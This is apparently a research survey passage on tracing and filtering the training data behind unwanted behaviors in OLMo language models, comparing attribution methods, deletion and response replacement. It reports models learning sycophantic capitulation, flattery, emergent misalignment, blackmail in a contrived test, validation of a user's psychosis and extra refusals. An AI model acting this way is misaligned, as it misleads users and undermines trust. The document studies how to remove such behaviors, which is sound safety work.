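| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation changes | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The EK-FAC result is weak because random deletion did almost as well. The test had about 800 answers per model, so sampling error alone could produce a gap of 1.8 percentage points. Filtering by activation changes led to half as much misalignment as filtering by EK-FAC, even though it removed fewer financial examples. It may have removed the more influential ones, or results may vary a lot between training runs.

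The probe and the judge can clearly identify a planted cause, as Kowal and colleagues also found with their probes on some datasets. But this test was much easier than the main experiment because the harmful examples shared one recognizable topic and made up half of the data, and each method could delete as many examples as there were harmful ones.

Subtler examples might be harder for a judge to catch. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one field at a time, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in every field produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice.

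### Spread through the data or learned earlier

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for why deletion failed. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviors through faint signals in so many examples that removing any small group makes little difference. Or the model may already have learned an assistant persona that includes these behaviors, and almost any assistant-like training may bring it out.

The persona explanation resembles a broader theory in *The Persona Selection Model*, where Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, coding examples with no political content could still produce a liberal lean by eliciting a character that has one.

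To test this, Rosser and Lee looked for the behaviors in the model before fine-tuning. It often failed to answer like an assistant, so they started its reasoning with "Okay," and, in a separate analysis, counted only usable answers. For some behaviors, this closed the whole gap between the original and fine-tuned models, but a gap remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusals. They also took answers from the released reasoning model, cut them off just before a behavior appeared and had the original model continue them. The original model showed most of the behaviors, but validating feelings and refusals seemed to be new.

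The persona explanation therefore works well for the political lean and for presenting both sides. It works less well for validating feelings. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model this behavior, but removing the flagged data didn't eliminate it.

OLMo 3's mid-training data included Tulu 3 data, which the developers later reused in Dolci. Deleting an example from the fine-tuning data might therefore not remove what the model had already learned from a similar example in mid-training. Rosser and Lee repeated some experiments with a version of OLMo 3 that hadn't gone through mid-training. Deletion worked somewhat better on that version, especially in reducing validation of feelings. This suggests that part of the behavior came from mid-training, whether as a complete persona or as separate habits.

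A signal can also be spread across many examples while depending on only a few tokens in each. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. A teacher model was given a favorite animal and wrote lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists became more likely to name the same animal as its favorite. When the animal was a dog and the student was Qwen2.5-3B, training on only the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest had the full effect. Ranking whole examples worked less well, and for OLMo 3 7B it had almost no effect for two of the three animals. Deleting whole examples can therefore fail even if a small share of the tokens carries the signal.

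### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

When flagged examples are deleted, the model's behavior in those cases depends on the rest of its training. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) compares deleting examples with replacing their responses. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's demonstrations. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the trained model often expressed doubt that it was 2026. This behavior largely disappeared when the researchers used OLMo's original responses to the same prompts.

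They then changed only the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses with OLMo's on those prompts removed the habit, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found a similar pattern for blackmail in a contrived test scenario when they did the same with 540 role-play prompts. Related behavior in the remaining Gemini responses was apparently enough to sustain these behaviors after the deletions.

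These results fit Luo and colleagues' finding that rewriting examples changes a model more than deleting them. They also show that when a behavior survives deletion, the deleted examples may still have influenced it.

### The limits of a small training run

Rosser and Lee used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

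With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs requires training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An update this restricted, trained on 1% of the data, may mainly bring out behavior the model already had. Full fine-tuning could teach the model more, and deleting the flagged data could then have a larger effect.

The small run also produced a poor assistant. Only 49% of its answers to the test questions were usable, compared with 14.5% before fine-tuning and 98% for the released model. Models with lower behavior scores were often worse assistants, so a drop in score could mean the model was answering badly rather than that it had lost the behavior.

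The judge's instructions may also have hurt its rankings. They were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences, such as deference to the user or a reluctance to disagree, which could have led the judge to overlook direct examples of a behavior. The bold-type and coding experiments don't depend on the judge, so they are stronger evidence that the behaviors are hard to remove, at least in a run of this size.

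### Refusals in OLMo 2 and sycophancy in OLMo 3

Xiao and Aranguri's 63% reduction in harmful answers came from preference pairs, but it also concerned refusals, so the contrast with Rosser and Lee's results could reflect the behavior more than the type of data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, which applies Xiao and Aranguri's method to another behavior in OLMo 3's preference pairs.

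In one test, a user asked OLMo 3 factual questions it could answer correctly and then objected to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Deleting up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs, chosen with a probe for this change, did not reduce the problem.

The pairs looked harmless. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 had a chosen response that gave in to a false correction. The cause seems to be the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model generally gives better answers, but it also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often.

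| Pairs used for DPO | Rate of switching to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B chosen, Qwen3-0.6B rejected | 35% |
| The same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of source models. The log ratio of the two source models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. A random 75,000 of the Qwen pairs were enough for the full effect, which helps explain why deleting 60,000 pairs failed.

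An audit of individual labels would probably miss this problem, because the chosen response is usually better. Flipping the labels would also teach the model to give worse answers, as it would for the flattery in Dolci's physics answers. Blank and colleagues instead recommend using source models that are similarly sycophantic.

### When a few hundred examples do matter

Some unwanted behaviors do have a small, identifiable cause. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traces several to Tulu 3's demonstrations using a tool called TURF. A language model first writes short descriptions of every training prompt and response, such as "uses formal vocabulary." A text-embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors, and k-means sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. Given a bad answer, TURF finds training responses with similar traits and counts which prompt groups occur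 most often with them.

For example, Tulu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in formal language. TURF traced this to coding datasets with unusually formal prompts. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

Murray and colleagues also confirmed by retraining why the model denies some true claims about inventions. About 250 of the 940,000 demonstrations correctly reject a false claim about an invention, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejected true claims in the same format, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the 250 examples made these false denials less common, as did adding examples that accept true claims. The retrained models still rejected over 90% of false claims.

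Adding examples seems the better fix when the original labels or responses are correct, because the model learns when the behavior applies. The 250 examples came from a larger dataset of about 11,000 that trains the model to challenge users. Removing that whole dataset lowered the general rate of false denials, so examples outside the 250 also contributed somewhat to even this narrow habit.

Rarity alone doesn't make a behavior easy to remove, since examples that validate feelings were also rare in Rosser and Lee's data. The invention questions had a distinctive format, and probably few other examples taught the model how to answer them. Deletion is more likely to work when the remaining data and earlier training don't lead to the same behavior.

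### Predicting changes in values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) examines whether the data as a whole can predict how a model's values will change. An attribution ranking doesn't answer this, because every dataset has a highest-ranked example. In one case, OLMo 3 learned during DPO to validate a user's psychosis. The pair ranked highest for this behavior rewarded compliance, but the lowest-ranked pair rewarded refusal, and the ranking couldn't explain why the model learned to comply.

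The researchers measured values with 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. An LLM judge rated how far the answers favored each value, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the ratings into a ranking. In OLMo 3 7B, safety-related values rose during training on demonstrations, fell during DPO and changed little during the final stage of reinforcement learning.

To predict the changes during DPO, the researchers averaged the projections of the difference vectors onto a direction for each value:

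predicted change in value k = average of d · v_k over all pairs

Here d is a pair's difference vector, computed from the pre-DPO model's activations, and v_k is a direction built from example responses that favor or oppose the value. A positive average doesn't guarantee that a value will rise, because many datasets may point partly in the same direction. The researchers therefore predicted only which values would rise or fall relative to the others.

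*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a workshop version of the study by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes during DPO. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't mean the method predicted changes in 265 separate values. A summary published by MATS, the research program that supported the work, attributes most of the change to a lower tendency to refuse, so the method may have detected little else. The researchers wrote new test questions that avoid refusals, but many of the values still tended to change together.

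Activations worked better than text embeddings for DPO, while embeddings worked better for demonstrations, except on a dataset of faulty code. That dataset weakened some safety-related values. The embeddings failed to predict this from the ordinary-looking coding prompts, but the activations gave a moderate correlation. Using just 1% of a dataset produced similar predictions, which supports the idea that signals about values are often spread throughout the data.

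The direction of a difference vector can still mislead. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the difference vectors point toward greater safety. Yet OLMo 3 became less safe after DPO on these pairs. The researchers attribute this to the chosen responses being much less safe than the answers the model would have given on its own. Correcting every label wouldn't fix the problem, because a difference vector compares the two responses only with each other.
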